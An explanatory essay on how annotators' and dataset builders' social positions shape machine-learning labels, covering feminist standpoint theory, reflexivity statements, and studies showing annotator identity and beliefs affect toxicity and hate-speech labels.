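# Positionality in machine-learning datasets: how annotators and researchers shape the data, and what reflexivity statements do

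## What positionality and reflexivity mean, and where people's judgment enters a dataset

A machine-learning system learns patterns from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Many learn from labelled datasets, which are collections of photographs, comments or chatbot answers that people have labelled ("pedestrian", "toxic", "the better answer"). The people who attach the labels are called annotators. Some are paid by the task on crowdsourcing platforms, some work for outsourcing firms, and some are students or experts. Dataset builders, who may be researchers, engineers, managers or paying clients, decide what the dataset contains and how annotators label it.

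Positionality is a person's social location and experience (such as gender, race, class, nationality, profession and politics) as these affect what they notice and how they judge. Reflexivity is the practice of examining how one's own position affects one's work. Both terms come from social research. *Using positionality and reflexivity to support equity in partnership‐driven research* traces "positionality" to anthropology and sociology, where ethnographers examined their own assumptions about the people they studied. In *Whose Ground Truth?*, Denton, Díaz and colleagues (2021) applied the word to annotators, to describe how an annotator's social identity shapes their understanding of the world. According to *QUINTA* (2025), computer scientists have used "reflexivity" inconsistently and with little connection to the social-science literature.

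Everyone has a position, but reflexivity takes effort, and people can skip it. For *The Data-Production Dispositif* (2022), Miceli and Posada collected 210 instruction documents that clients had written for data workers in Latin America. In one, the examples for the category "mail truck" were all United States Postal Service vehicles. Whoever wrote that category probably saw no need to explain it, which reflects their position. Reflexivity would have meant asking what an annotator in Caracas would understand "mail truck" to mean.

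### Who decides what, from the task to the documentation

Whoever wants the model chooses the task, and annotators may never learn what their labels are for. Miceli, Schuessler and Yang (2020), in *Between Subjectivity and Imposition*, observed work at two annotation firms, one in Buenos Aires and one in Sofia. A Spanish client had sent the Sofia firm photographs of damaged cars to label. The firm's founder believed the client was building a tool for insurance claims, but the annotator who coordinated the project did not know what the labels were for and had not asked.

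The client normally sets the categories too. For one face-labelling task, Miceli and Posada found the list "White, African American, Latinx or Hispanic, Asian, Indian, Ambiguous", which made little sense to many of the Latin American workers they interviewed. But in Buenos Aires, Miceli and colleagues watched a team invent its own categories for vehicles in footage of a gas station. The annotators agreed on cars, buses, trucks, motorcycles and vans, then added pick-ups, SUVs and semi-trucks, and wondered whether an ambulance needed its own class. A team leader and a quality analyst approved each addition. The analyst described the job as trying to guess what the client would value most, so the client's preferences influenced the categories even though the client had left them open.

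Someone must also choose the items in a dataset. *Is a picture of a bird a bird* (Parrish, Laszlo and Aroyo, 2023) describes a public challenge in which the organisers fixed 23 labels, and ten participants from five countries then chose the images and submitted more than 14,000 image-label pairs. Sometimes annotators supply the material themselves. Workers at an Argentine firm photographed their own and their relatives' identity cards because a client wanted a model that could spot forgeries.

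Instructions usually start with the client and pass through other people before reaching annotators. *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (2025) draws on interviews with people who make data for perception systems, the software that interprets camera or sensor data. One interviewee complained of guidelines that ran to 140 pages. Another said the instructions had lost parts or changed by the time annotators received them.

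The platform or outsourcing firm recruits the annotators, often without the client seeing how. The machine-learning practitioners interviewed for *Whose AI Dream?* (2022) had little or no idea who their annotators were or how the firm had trained them. Outsiders know even less. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) cites an analysis showing that the developers of major language models virtually stopped reporting annotators' backgrounds and training after 2022.

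Annotators then label the data under supervision. At the firms that Miceli and colleagues visited, annotators took doubts to a reviewer, who could pass them to a team leader, then to a quality analyst and finally to the client, who made the final decision. Staff at both firms defined quality as, more or less, doing what the client expects. On the platforms that Miceli and Posada studied, requesters counted answers that differed from their own as inaccurate, and some threatened in their instructions to ban workers or withhold their pay. An annotator in that situation has good reason to give the answer the requester wants and keep a different reading to herself, so the finished labels may hide some differences in how annotators interpreted the items.

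When several annotators label the same item, the dataset builder combines their labels into one, a step called aggregation. Builders usually take a majority vote for yes-or-no labels and an average for ratings on a scale, though some projects let an expert settle disputes. The result is the ground truth, the label that later users treat as correct when they train or test a model. Cambo and Gergle (2022), in *Model Positionality and Computational Reflexivity*, point out that data scientists share no standard measure of agreement between annotators and no minimum level of agreement for accepting a set of labels. Each data scientist decides individually, and a slight majority is often enough to make a label the ground truth.

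The last step is documentation, which is again the builder's job. Miceli and colleagues found that the firms did not record most steps, including who had decided what. In *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024) advise builders to record how they selected annotators, how many items each one labelled and whom they filtered out. They also advise builders to publish the individual labels where they can.

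### Neighbouring ideas

Two annotators may tick the same boxes for age, sex and nationality, but if one of them has spent three years moderating a forum where strangers harassed her, they will probably read a veiled threat differently. Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026) argue in *Activating the Annotator* that a form filled in at recruitment names a position without bringing the relevant experience to bear on the item being labelled. Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026) stress in *Label from Somewhere* that a facet of identity that matters for one judgment may be irrelevant to the next. People in the same category also need not share a view. Cambo and Gergle cite a dataset of toxic comments in which the women agreed with one another less than the men did.

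People in similar positions can hold opposite opinions on a particular question. Two nurses may disagree about whether a chatbot should give drug doses at all, but both are likely to notice that its answer doesn't account for the patient's weight. An annotator without medical training could easily miss this.

Implicit bias is an association or attitude that affects a person's judgment without their intent or awareness. For example, an annotator might rate comments in one dialect as ruder while sincerely believing that she treats all dialects alike. A person's position can affect their judgment even when they are fully aware of its influence. One platform worker, knowingly drawing on his own position, told Miceli and Posada that requesters would not count "kick the latinos out" as hateful, but that a Latino would read it differently.

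Careless errors are misclicks and misread instructions. An annotator who accidentally labels a cake recipe "toxic" will withdraw the label when she sees it again, whereas one who chose the label because she recognised a taunt will stand by it. Separating error from real disagreement is harder across a whole dataset, and *VariErr NLI* (2024) offers a procedure and a test dataset for doing so. The proportion of each matters because dataset builders have long treated disagreement as error. Xu and colleagues report that annotators disagreed on more than 30% of the examples in two datasets where they had compared or rated chatbot answers, and that pure error accounted for fewer than a quarter of those disagreements. That leaves a good deal of real disagreement, although some of it will come from vague questions and differences of taste that have little to do with anyone's social position.

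Positionality differs from a financial conflict of interest. In *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest*, Bero and Grundy (2016) propose tests for what counts as a conflict in biomedical research. One test is whether the researcher can get rid of the interest. She can sell her shares in a company whose product she is evaluating, but she can't give up her training as a linguist. They add that a conflict of interest pushes results in a predictable direction, such as towards the sponsor, and that its influence can spread beyond one person, since a sponsor can fund a whole field. Beliefs, identity and training fail these tests, so Bero and Grundy would have institutions disclose and manage financial conflicts and use reflexivity for the rest. They worry that treating personal experience as a conflict excludes the people with a stake in a question, while others, who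 also have a position, are treated as neutral.

### Two meanings of "bias"

The word "bias" can be confusing here because it has a statistical sense and a social one. In statistics, bias is the gap between an estimator's average value and the true value. If a dataset builder treats the mean of all the annotators' labels as the truth about an item, an annotator whose label is far from that mean counts as statistically biased. Social bias is prejudice or unfairness towards a person or group.

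Fleisig and colleagues argue that people in machine learning confuse statistical bias with social bias, assuming that an annotator whose labels are far from the average must be prejudiced, or at least bad at the job. This inference fails because, if the annotator belongs to the community that the item concerns and knows its context better than the others do, the mean may be the socially biased label and the outlier the best-informed one. Distance from the mean alone can't show whether an annotator is well informed or unreliable, since a spammer who clicks at random also lands far from it.

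### An invented example: three votes to two

In a hypothetical case, five annotators vote on whether a comment is toxic. The comment repeats a phrase that sounds harmless to most people but that members of a certain minority have had shouted at them in the street. Ana, Ben and Carl vote "not toxic", while Dina and Emre, the only members of that minority on the panel, vote "toxic".

With "toxic" as 1 and "not toxic" as 0, the mean is 0.4. Dina's and Emre's labels each differ from the mean by 0.6 and the other three by 0.4, so the two people who recognised the phrase have the larger statistical bias. The majority vote makes the ground truth "not toxic". If the builder also grades annotators by how often they match the majority, this comment counts against Dina and Emre, and enough comments like it could get them removed from the project.

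A different group of five annotators might include three members of the minority. If they read the same comment under the same instructions, and each votes as their counterparts did, the label changes to "toxic" by three votes to two because different people were recruited.

Random selection will seldom produce that second panel. Suppose one person in ten in the annotator pool belongs to the minority, and all of them would vote "toxic" while everyone else would vote "not toxic". (Real groups are never so uniform.) If the builder draws five people at random, there is a less than 1% chance that the panel will include the three minority members needed for a "toxic" label. In 59% of draws, the panel has no minority members and votes "not toxic" unanimously. Even if the minority made up 40% of the pool, only about 32% of panels would return "toxic". Drawing more panels the same way would not help,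 because most of them would also return "not toxic".

After aggregation, the file contains only the comment and the label "not toxic". A comment that all five annotators labeled "not toxic" gets the same entry, so a model trained on the file can't distinguish the two cases. The builder could store the share of "toxic" votes, 0.4, which preserves the split but not who was on which side. Storing all five votes with each annotator's group membership preserves both, but somewhat reduces the annotators' privacy.

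None of this proves that "toxic" is the correct label. The first panel may be enough for a builder who wants to know how a typical reader takes the comment, provided the annotator pool resembles the readers, but its five annotators are the wrong people to ask whether the comment will hurt the people it mentions.

### An easy case and a hard one

When annotators are asked whether a clear photograph of a junction at noon contains a traffic light, their class or politics should make no difference, and a lone "no" is almost certainly a mistake. The dataset's builder has to settle most of the remaining difficulties. *Dataset Definition Standard (DDS)* (2021) uses traffic lights as its example of an object that takes many forms but needs the same label in all of them, so the builder has to decide whether a pedestrian signal or a traffic light on a poster counts. Blur, distance and bad light can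 also make the answer unclear. *Ambiguous Annotations* (2024), on street scenes, separates ordinary label noise, where the right answer is visible and somebody got it wrong, from images in which nobody can fully observe the true label. Two people may disagree about such an image for reasons unrelated to their social positions.

Raters can disagree even about labels that look easy, though. In the challenge that Parrish and colleagues describe, raters in the United States, India and Canada checked labels as plain as "bird" and "lipstick". For 38.5% of the 10,668 distinct image-label pairs, neither "yes" nor "no" reached 66% of the votes. For one image, answers differed sharply by country, with 92% of the American raters accepting "bird" and 86% of the Indian raters unsure. A second group was asked whether a machine had labelled the image correctly, instead of labelling it directly, and 35.8%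 of the pairs that both groups saw changed category, mostly into or out of "ambiguous". Either the new wording or the new raters could have caused those changes. The challenge's participants had also picked these images because they expected them to fool a machine, so the figures are weak evidence about ordinary photographs.

Whether a joke is demeaning depends on what it implies about someone and on how people like them have heard it before, so looking harder at the text does not help. *Don't Take it Personally* (2022) analyses ratings of online humour in which women found texts about LGBT people more offensive than men did, and men found texts about religion more offensive than women did. Women also tended to rate offensive texts as less funny, while men tolerated the offence more. A dissenting vote on such a text could be a mistake or could just as well be a competent reading from another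 position, and a majority vote treats both the same way.

A dataset's builder can narrow the question that annotators have to answer. Denton and colleagues note that a dataset meant to capture a platform's own policy may require annotators to set their lived experience aside and apply the rule. An annotator then has to say whether a joke breaks the rule on demeaning content, which is easier than judging whether the joke is demeaning. The people who wrote the rule have already decided most of what counts as demeaning, and to whom.

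## The feminist argument for reflexivity, and how it reached computing

By the 1980s, feminist researchers in biology and the social sciences had found sexist assumptions in many accepted findings. The original scientists were supposedly neutral, while the people who corrected their work often had openly political aims. In *Rethinking Standpoint Epistemology*, Harding (1993) asked how politically guided research could have produced the less distorted results. The philosophical case for reflexivity comes largely from feminist attempts to answer that question.

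Harding only partly accepts the view that the older work was bad science, and that its bias would have disappeared if scientists had followed the existing rules more carefully. When several people repeat an experiment, values on which they differ tend to show, because their results vary while the thing they are studying stays the same. An assumption they all share produces no variation, so repeating the experiment can't reveal it.

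Dataset builders use a similar check when they measure how often annotators agree. If the client who illustrated "mail truck" with United States Postal Service vehicles had hired only American annotators, those annotators would probably have agreed on nearly every image, and nobody would have noticed that the category was based on American mail trucks. The agreement rate doesn't show whether annotators agree because they are right or because they share a blind spot.

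### Situated knowledge

*Situated Knowledges* (Haraway, 1988) describes feminists as caught between two views of science. Social constructionists treated scientific claims as moves in a contest for power. This view had helped feminists challenge hostile research, but Haraway complains that it left them little reason to trust their own claims and gave them another excuse for not learning physics. Feminist empiricists kept the ordinary aim of describing the world as it is. Haraway wants to admit that every claim depends on the history of the people who make it, and still insist on "faithful accounts of a 'real' world".

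Haraway's solution starts from eyesight. A dog has very few retinal cells for colour and a large part of its brain devoted to smell, so it perceives a street differently from its owner. A space probe sends back digital signals, which people assemble and colour into what looks like a snapshot of Jupiter. Dog, owner and probe each detect something real and miss things that the others detect. Haraway calls the pretence of seeing everything from nowhere in particular the "god trick". Since nobody can do this, she concludes that only a partial view can be objective.

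She also calls a claim irresponsible if nobody can tell where it comes from, because then nobody can hold its maker to account. A dataset published without a record of who chose its categories has this problem, because a user who finds a category strange has no one to ask.

Haraway thinks there is good reason to trust the views of subjugated people, who have a decent chance of spotting the god trick. But she says their views are not "innocent" and need the same critical examination as anyone else's. She also warns more powerful people against romanticising those views or claiming to see from a position they don't occupy.

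### Standpoint theory and strong objectivity

Standpoint theorists argue that research should start from the lives of marginalized people. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Standpoint Theory*, feminist versions have started from women's lived experience, particularly of caring work. Harding traces the idea to Hegel, who asked what one could learn about masters and slaves by starting from the slave's life, and to Marx, Engels and Lukács, who asked the same about workers. In the 1970s several feminists independently adapted the idea to relations between women and men.

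Harding separates two claims. The first is that all attempts at knowledge are socially situated, meaning that they start from somebody's place in society. The second is that some places are better starting points than others. The second claim doesn't follow from the first, so it needs its own argument.

Her main example comes from the sociologist Dorothy Smith. Women do most of the work of looking after people's bodies and the places where people live, which frees men in ruling groups to concentrate on abstract work. The better women do this work, the less those men notice it as work, and it begins to seem natural. Someone who starts from women's lives will ask why this work falls to women and how that affects the economy, the family and the state, questions that a sociologist who has never had to think about who cleans the office is less likely to ask.

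Harding claims a narrower advantage for marginalised standpoints than critics often suppose. She says that marginalised lives supply the problems for research but not the solutions, which may lie in the conduct of the people at the centre who make policy. She calls starting from marginalised lives necessary but not sufficient for maximising objectivity. For a dataset of online abuse, this would mean that people who have suffered the abuse are well placed to say which phrases the categories leave out, though anyone can count how often those phrases occur.

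Harding calls her alternative to neutrality "strong objectivity". In the usual view, as she describes it, scientific method covers how researchers test hypotheses but not how they choose a problem and define its key concepts. Values that enter at those earlier stages therefore go untested. Strong objectivity requires researchers to investigate themselves and their community as critically as they investigate their subject, which she calls "strong reflexivity". She doesn't think they can do this alone, because a really critical study of scientists has to start from the lives of people whom the scientific community has marginalised. In a dataset project, strong reflexivity would have to begin with the choice of task and categories, before anyone labels the data.

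Harding considers the obvious objection that researchers could improve their methods in this way and keep neutrality as the goal. She replies that even the improved results would carry the assumptions of their time, and that it would be odd to tell researchers to use political values to reach results free of them. In *Strong objectivity*, Harding (1995) goes further and calls the ideal of neutrality an obstacle where distorting interests have shaped a project from the start. Her argument works well against anyone who thinks they have achieved neutrality, but less well against someone who treats it as a direction to move in. Harding herself wants to remove loyalty to either gender from the results of research.

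### The charges of relativism and essentialism

Haraway holds that all knowledge comes from a position, but she denies that every position is as good as any other. She calls relativism the twin of the god trick because a relativist claims to stand everywhere equally, which amounts to standing nowhere, and so avoids having to defend any particular view.

Harding accepts sociological relativism, the observation that different people believe different things, but rejects judgmental relativism, the view that their beliefs are equally valid. For example, scientists once claimed that when women took mathematics courses, their wombs wandered around their bodies. Harding doesn't regard that claim as true for the people who made it. The claim and its denial conflict, just as "the earth is flat" conflicts with "the earth is round".

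The distinction applies well to datasets. Storing every annotator's vote records their disagreement without implying that all of them are right. Someone may still have to decide whether a comment is harmful, and may have good reasons to trust the annotators who were outvoted.

A harder problem is that whoever ranks the starting points also has a position. Harding concedes in a note that scientists don't stand outside history when they choose the most favourable location, and says this is why reflexivity matters so much. But reflexivity only partly solves the problem, since reflexive people have positions too. One could instead judge starting points by whether the questions they raised led to findings that people in other positions could confirm. The advantage of a marginalised starting point would then have to be shown case by case, which fits Harding's view that the advantage lies in the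 questions it raises.

Critics accuse standpoint theorists of essentialism, the idea that all members of a group share a nature that gives them the same outlook. They say standpoint theorists think women understand sexism simply because they are women. Harding denies that there is a typical woman's life to start from. Liberal feminists began with educated women in Europe and the United States, Marxist feminists with women in wage work, and these women's interests often conflicted. She also points out that Hegel was not a slave and Marx was not a factory worker. She writes that feminists who are women "are made, not born". Haraway likewise says that nobody sees critically just by being a woman or a colonised person.

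On this account, people achieve a standpoint by reflecting on their situation, often with others, rather than inheriting it. Harding argues that to do this, members of dominant groups must, among other things, listen attentively to marginalised people, learn their history, join in their causes and examine their own part in disadvantaging them. In *Objectivity for Sciences from Below*, Harding similarly treats a standpoint as a position a person adopts outside a discipline to get enough distance to criticise it.

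The reply answers the criticism, but it also limits what a dataset builder can claim. A builder who recruits five women gets the positions of five women, but the women could develop a standpoint only if they had some chance to compare their experiences and criticise the task. Platform workers who label alone, under threat of losing their pay, have very little chance to do either. Recruiting women may still improve the labels, because a person can recognise an insult from experience without a theory of why people use it.

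An all-male team might also use this reply to justify hiring no women, by saying that it had thought from women's lives as Marx had from workers' lives. Harding rules this out by requiring that women actively direct the agenda. She quotes the sociologist Patricia Hill Collins, who argued that other groups can help develop Black feminist thought but can't produce it without Black women.

### From philosophy to interface design

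These ideas entered computing partly through human-computer interaction (HCI), the study of how people use computers and how to design for them. In *Feminist HCI* (2010), Bardzell complained that "the user", the field's central figure, still had no gender. She proposed using standpoint theory to study "marginal" users and expose designers' unexamined assumptions. Her summary of the theory is looser than Harding's, because she says that women's restricted roles give them different knowledge from men's but leaves out the work of turning experience into a standpoint.

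Bardzell then proposed six qualities of feminist design. She said that none was unique to feminism and that what mattered was having them together.

| Quality | What it asks of a design | One of Bardzell's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Pluralism | Resist a single, supposedly universal point of view | Whirlpool's "World Washer", which destroyed saris in south India |
| Participation | Involve users in making and evaluating it | Scandinavian projects that brought workers into the design of their own systems |
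| Advocacy | Aim at a better society, while questioning the designer's idea of "better" | Phone services giving farmers crop and weather information |
| Ecology | Consider effects on everyone it touches | A 1900s kitchen cabinet that tied women more closely to housework |
| Embodiment | Treat users as people with bodies, emotions and desires | Research on emotion, sexuality and whole-body interaction |
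| Self-disclosure | Make visible how the software defines its user | Amazon's explanations of its recommendations |

"Self-disclosure" here refers to disclosure by software, not by authors as in a positionality statement. After Bardzell bought books for her research on sexuality, Amazon began showing her erotic fiction on a computer she used at the office. A link marked "Fix this recommendation" told her which purchases lay behind each suggestion and let her exclude them, so she could see what kind of customer Amazon took her for and object to it.

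Advocacy is closer to reflexivity. Bardzell saw that designers who only serve existing needs may help preserve harmful arrangements, while those who try to change society may impose their own values on users. She wanted designers to question their own position and share decisions with the people affected. Dataset builders face the same choice when they decide whether to copy a platform's definition of abuse or write a better one.

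In *Towards a feminist HCI methodology*, Bardzell and Bardzell (2011) moved the discussion from what designers make to how HCI researchers work. As more of the field took on social change, they turned to feminist social science, where feminists had spent years studying how values enter the collection and interpretation of data, and what this means for objectivity. This made the philosophy relevant to anyone in computing who gathers data about people, even if they never design an interface.

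### *Data Feminism* and the data scientist's position

*Data Feminism* (D'Ignazio and Klein, 2020) brought the argument to data science. It applies Haraway's "god trick" to charts, which seem to show everything from above. One example is a pair of graphics that the *New York Times* made in 2012 from the same American jobs report. The one drawn from the Democrats' perspective had a thick downward arrow to stress that unemployment was falling, and the one from the Republicans' perspective had a line at 8% to stress how long unemployment had stayed high. Both were accurate, and either could have run alone without most readers questioning its framing.

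They make a similar point about the underlying records. At a hackathon in Massachusetts, the data-studies scholar Yanni Loukissas found an entry from a South Carolina library that gave an item's location as "upstate". People in South Carolina know this as the western end of the state, but a New Yorker would think of somewhere else. An outsider who replaced the entry with a standard place name would also remove a clue to who had written it.

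D'Ignazio and Klein recommend that data scientists disclose their methods, their decisions and their own positions, a practice they call reflexivity. They do this in the introduction to their book, where they describe themselves as two straight, white, middle-class women in the United States with four advanced degrees between them. They add that they can't speak about racism from experience, though they can learn about it and discuss white people's part in it. In *An antidote to the orthodoxy*, a review of the book, Birhane welcomed its challenge to a data science in which the data scientist's background and motives stay invisible.

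Their definition combines examining a team's assumptions with publishing a statement about the team. These are worth separating because a team can do either without the other.

### The argument, premise by premise

None of these writers sets out the argument in steps, but it can be put together from their work roughly like this:

1. People who make datasets judge from a social position.
2. That position affects the content of their judgments.
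3. A position that nobody states passes for neutrality.
4. Examining the position makes the resulting knowledge better.
5. Therefore, people who make datasets should practise reflexivity.

It is hard to deny that people judge from a position, and Harding says this applies to feminist claims as much as to any others. Because the premise applies to every dataset, it can't help anyone identify the ones that have a problem.

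Much more depends on whether a person's position changes their judgments. Harding says social forces shape researchers without determining what they think, which leaves open how large the effect is in a given case. The effect could easily be large when someone judges a joke about a minority, and should be close to zero when they label a traffic light at noon.

Harding tries to extend her argument to the natural sciences. She says that scientists never study trees, rocks or electrons untouched by human concerns, because they inherit concepts from earlier scientists and can't criticise all of them at once. This is plausible as a claim about concepts, but it gives no reason to expect that two astronomers with different upbringings, using the same instruments and definitions, will measure different orbits.

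When labels can be checked, position matters mostly to which question is asked and how people interpret the answer. D'Ignazio and Klein give an example. A 1990 law requires American colleges to publish statistics on campus crime, including sexual assault. Three journalism students found that Williams College, which is small and rural, appeared to have an epidemic of assaults, while the much larger Boston University reported strikingly few. They compared the figures with anonymous surveys, interviewed survivors, and concluded that many colleges with high numbers gave survivors more support. Anybody could check whether a spreadsheet reproduced a college's figure correctly. The mistake was to read a count of reports as a count of assaults, and people who knew why survivors stay silent were less likely to make it. Colleges also had a financial incentive to report low numbers, so position was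 not the only influence.

The claim that an unstated position passes for neutrality can be about readers or about the people who made the data. As evidence about readers, D'Ignazio and Klein cite a sociological analysis by Helen Kennedy and colleagues, who found that features such as clean layouts, geometric shapes and a source note make people see a chart as factual. A dataset with one label per item looks at least as plain, but a study of charts can't show how people read datasets.

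The premise that unstated positions pass for neutral holds mainly for positions that the audience shares or thinks of as normal. Haraway argues that white men count as the "unmarked" case, so their view appears to be no particular view at all. But colleagues may suspect a Latino annotator of bias when he marks an anti-Latino comment as hateful, even if he has said nothing about his position. Makers who share the positions that pass for neutral are also the least likely to notice them, so the premise supports self-examination as well as disclosure.

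The weakest premise is that examining one's position improves the result. Harding's evidence is the successes of feminist research, but a fair test would also count the politically guided projects that went wrong. Haraway, who largely agrees with Harding, wishes Harding had spent more time remembering that social and scientific revolutions have not always been liberating. Harding says that values which advance democracy have "systematically" produced less distorted beliefs than others, but she says so in passing, without demonstrating it.

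Haraway doubts that people have direct access to themselves, so a builder who examines her background only by thinking about it may miss the assumption that matters and become more confident. The corrections that D'Ignazio and Klein describe mostly came from outside. In 2014 the news site *FiveThirtyEight* reported more than 3,600 kidnappings of young women in Nigeria in a single year. It had used a database compiled from news reports and counted repeated coverage as separate crimes. The political scientist Erin Simpson pointed out the error because she knew how such databases work. The reporter might have caught it by asking what someone outside the field would not understand about the data, but a list of the reporter's social identities would not have helped.

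The same is true of their account of eviction records. Princeton University's Eviction Lab wanted data it could compare across the United States, and bought records from a broker. Housing groups in California, including one that made maps with tenants, said they had found three times as many evictions in the state as the lab showed. The lab's director, Matthew Desmond, accepted that its California figures were too low. His motive was reasonable, since a national comparison needs standardised records, but people closer to the evictions had the better count. Self-examination would have improved the lab's data only if it had led the staff to work with those groups.

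The premise is therefore most plausible when the examination leads makers to change something, such as by consulting someone who sees the task differently or rewriting a category. Even then, what counts as "better" depends on the dataset. An eviction dataset is better if its total is closer to the actual number of evictions. A dataset of demeaning jokes has no correct total to match, and the better one may be the one that records who found each joke demeaning.

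Even if all four premises are true, whether a team should reflect on its members' positions also depends on what else it could do with the time. A team labelling traffic lights would probably gain more from spending an extra hour on blurred photographs than on discussing its members' backgrounds. A team defining hate speech has much more to gain from that discussion, especially before it fixes the categories. The duty is also greater for builders and clients than for annotators, who can notice that a category makes no sense but usually can't change it.

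The conclusion is about what people should do while they make a dataset. Justifying a written positionality statement also requires showing that readers can use it and that it reports the part of the authors' position that affected the data. Harding's theory gives limited help with this. She writes that "personal fingerprints are not the problem" she wants to solve, because her target is the assumptions that a whole community shares. Authors who list their race, gender and nationality may leave out those assumptions because neither they nor their readers have noticed them. A note of who chose the category "Ambiguous" for a set of faces, and why, could serve the accountability that Haraway wants better than a description of the authors.

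## Evidence that annotators' identities and beliefs change the labels

Harding's theory does not specify how much a person's position changes a particular judgment. Researchers have measured this mostly for offensive language, usually by asking people from different groups to label the same texts. These comparisons can show that groups label differently, but they give weaker evidence about why, because researchers cannot assign annotators a race or an upbringing, and people who differ in those ways also differ in others.

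### Activists and crowd workers

In 2016 Zeerak Waseem compared how feminist and antiracist activists labelled tweets for racism and sexism with how crowd workers recruited without any selection did. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal, Rosen and colleagues, 2022) reports that the crowd workers were more likely to call a tweet racist or sexist when it was neither. This treats the activists' labels as correct, but the result is the opposite of what someone who expects activists to overuse these labels would have predicted.

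The activists probably differed from the crowd in knowledge, politics and motivation, so the comparison can't separate these influences. Using expert labels also didn't prevent racial disparities. Goyal and colleagues cite a later test of a classifier, a model that sorts items into categories, trained on expert labels. It flagged tweets in language associated with Black Americans as sexist nearly twice as often as tweets in language associated with white Americans.

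*SemEval-2023 Task 10* (2023), a competition for systems that detect online sexism, found a more extreme form of the same pattern. The organisers had 200 posts whose labels they trusted, 57 of them sexist, and paid 176 crowd workers to label them, seven to a post. The workers' majority vote was right on about 96% of the sexist posts but only 4% of the others, or roughly 61 of the 200 posts overall. The organisers then trained 19 women to label the same posts, and the women's majority vote was right on 96% of them.

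This is weak evidence about the effect of gender, because the women had also received training in the organisers' definitions. Crowd workers who label nearly everything sexist may have misunderstood the task or guessed what the client wanted. But the result does show that collecting seven votes per item does not correct a mistake the voters share.

### How a dialect becomes a classifier's error

In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) studied the labelling of African American English (AAE) as offensive. AAE is a dialect used by many Black Americans and some other people. Some AAE phrases sound rude to outsiders but neutral to speakers. Perspective, a toxicity detector from Google's sister company Jigsaw, scored "I saw his ass yesterday" above 90% for toxicity and "I saw him yesterday" below 10%.

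Sap and colleagues took two sets of tweets, of about 25,000 and 100,000, that many researchers had used to train hate-speech detectors. Crowd workers had labelled both. Since tweets don't record the author's race, the researchers used a statistical model to estimate from a tweet's words how likely it was to be in AAE. In the smaller set, this probability had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive", and in the larger set, one of 0.35 with "abusive". (Correlations run from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relationship.)

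The correlation alone doesn't prove that the annotators were at fault. The search for the smaller set's tweets started from a list of hate-speech terms, so its AAE tweets may have been unusually full of words that get flagged.

Whatever caused the association, the classifiers that the researchers trained on these labels reproduced it. The classifier trained on the smaller set wrongly marked as offensive 46.3% of the AAE tweets that annotators had not called offensive, compared with 9.0% of such tweets in white-aligned English. The classifier trained on the larger set wrongly marked 26.0% of non-abusive AAE tweets as "abusive", compared with 4.5% of those in white-aligned English. Both classifiers made the opposite error, labeling harmful tweets as harmless, more often for white-aligned English than for AAE.

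Accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem. The classifier trained on the smaller set matched the annotators on 94.3% of AAE tweets and 87.5% of white-aligned ones, so it appeared to work better for AAE. This is probably because annotators had labelled more than three quarters of that set offensive, and an even larger share of its AAE tweets, so a classifier that called an AAE tweet offensive usually agreed with them. The false-alarm rate also leaves out the annotators' own mistakes, because if they had misread a friendly tweet as offensive and the classifier did the same, its answer counted as correct.

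The researchers then ran the classifiers on other tweets. In a collection of 56 million, the classifier trained on the smaller set gave AAE tweets an average 38.7% probability of being offensive, compared with 18.5% for white-aligned tweets. For users who had reported their own race, the averages were 20.0% for African Americans and 13.5% for white people. Sap and colleagues interpret these gaps as bias because they assume that tweets in the two dialects are equally toxic on average. They state this assumption but did not test it.

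A controlled experiment with 1,351 tweets tested whether prompting annotators to consider a tweet's dialect or its author's race changed their labels. One group saw only the tweet. A second also saw the tweet's likely dialect and was told to treat it as a clue to the author's race. A third was asked to consider the author's likely race directly. Each tweet received five annotations per condition. For tweets in African American English, the share of annotations saying the tweet could offend someone fell from 42.5% in the first group to 33.1% in the second and 30.1% in the third.

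This is better evidence of a cause than a comparison between demographic groups, because the researchers controlled what the workers were told. It shows that labels depended on what workers knew, or had in mind, about a tweet's author. The researchers did not test whether Black annotators would have labelled the tweets differently, since 75% of the workers described themselves as white and their labels were not compared with those of the rest.

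Later moderation systems still have difficulty telling a harmful message from a harmless one that looks like it. In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) tested five open systems in eleven languages on pairs of these messages, such as a slur used as an attack and the same slur used with affection. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system did worse than an individual native speaker. Two of the three researchers work for a company, Tuteliq. The study tested systems rather than annotators, so the result can't show how much of the failure comes from labels.

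### What annotators believe

If two annotators of the same race disagree about whether a joke is racist, their opinions may explain the disagreement better than their demographics. Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) therefore asked annotators about both in *Annotators with Attitudes*. They recruited 641 Americans, 85% of them white and 13% Black, to rate 15 posts from 1 to 5 for how offensive and how racist they were. Five posts expressed prejudice against Black people, five were in African American English (AAE), and five contained swearing that wasn't aimed at anyone. The annotators then filled in questionnaires on seven attitudes. These included how harmful they thought hate speech was and what the researchers call "racist beliefs", measured by agreement with statements that deny racial inequality or express resentment of minorities.

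Annotators' attitudes strongly predicted how they rated the anti-Black posts, while their race mattered less. Annotators with higher scores for racist beliefs rated the posts as less racist (a correlation of −0.57) and less offensive (−0.51). Those who thought hate speech harmful rated the posts as more racist (0.53), and conservatives rated them as less racist than liberals did (−0.44). Black annotators gave the posts an average offensiveness rating of 3.85, compared with 3.59 from white annotators, and the two groups did not differ significantly in how racist they rated the posts.

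These correlations use each person's average rating over five posts. Averaging removes some of the noise in individual ratings, so beliefs will correlate more weakly with any single label. In a second study, designed to be more like ordinary annotation, 173 annotators rated 571 posts, with six annotators per post. Annotators with more racist beliefs again gave anti-Black posts lower ratings, but several of the other associations were not statistically significant.

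The results for AAE were less clear. In the first study, annotators' racist beliefs correlated only weakly (0.09) with rating AAE posts as racist, and not significantly with rating them as offensive. In the second study, where AAE posts could also contain swearing or slurs, conservatives rated them as more offensive and more racist. Black and white annotators did not differ significantly on AAE posts in either study, although the researchers had expected them to. The researchers suggest this is because Black Americans vary in how they view the dialect and many other people now use it online.

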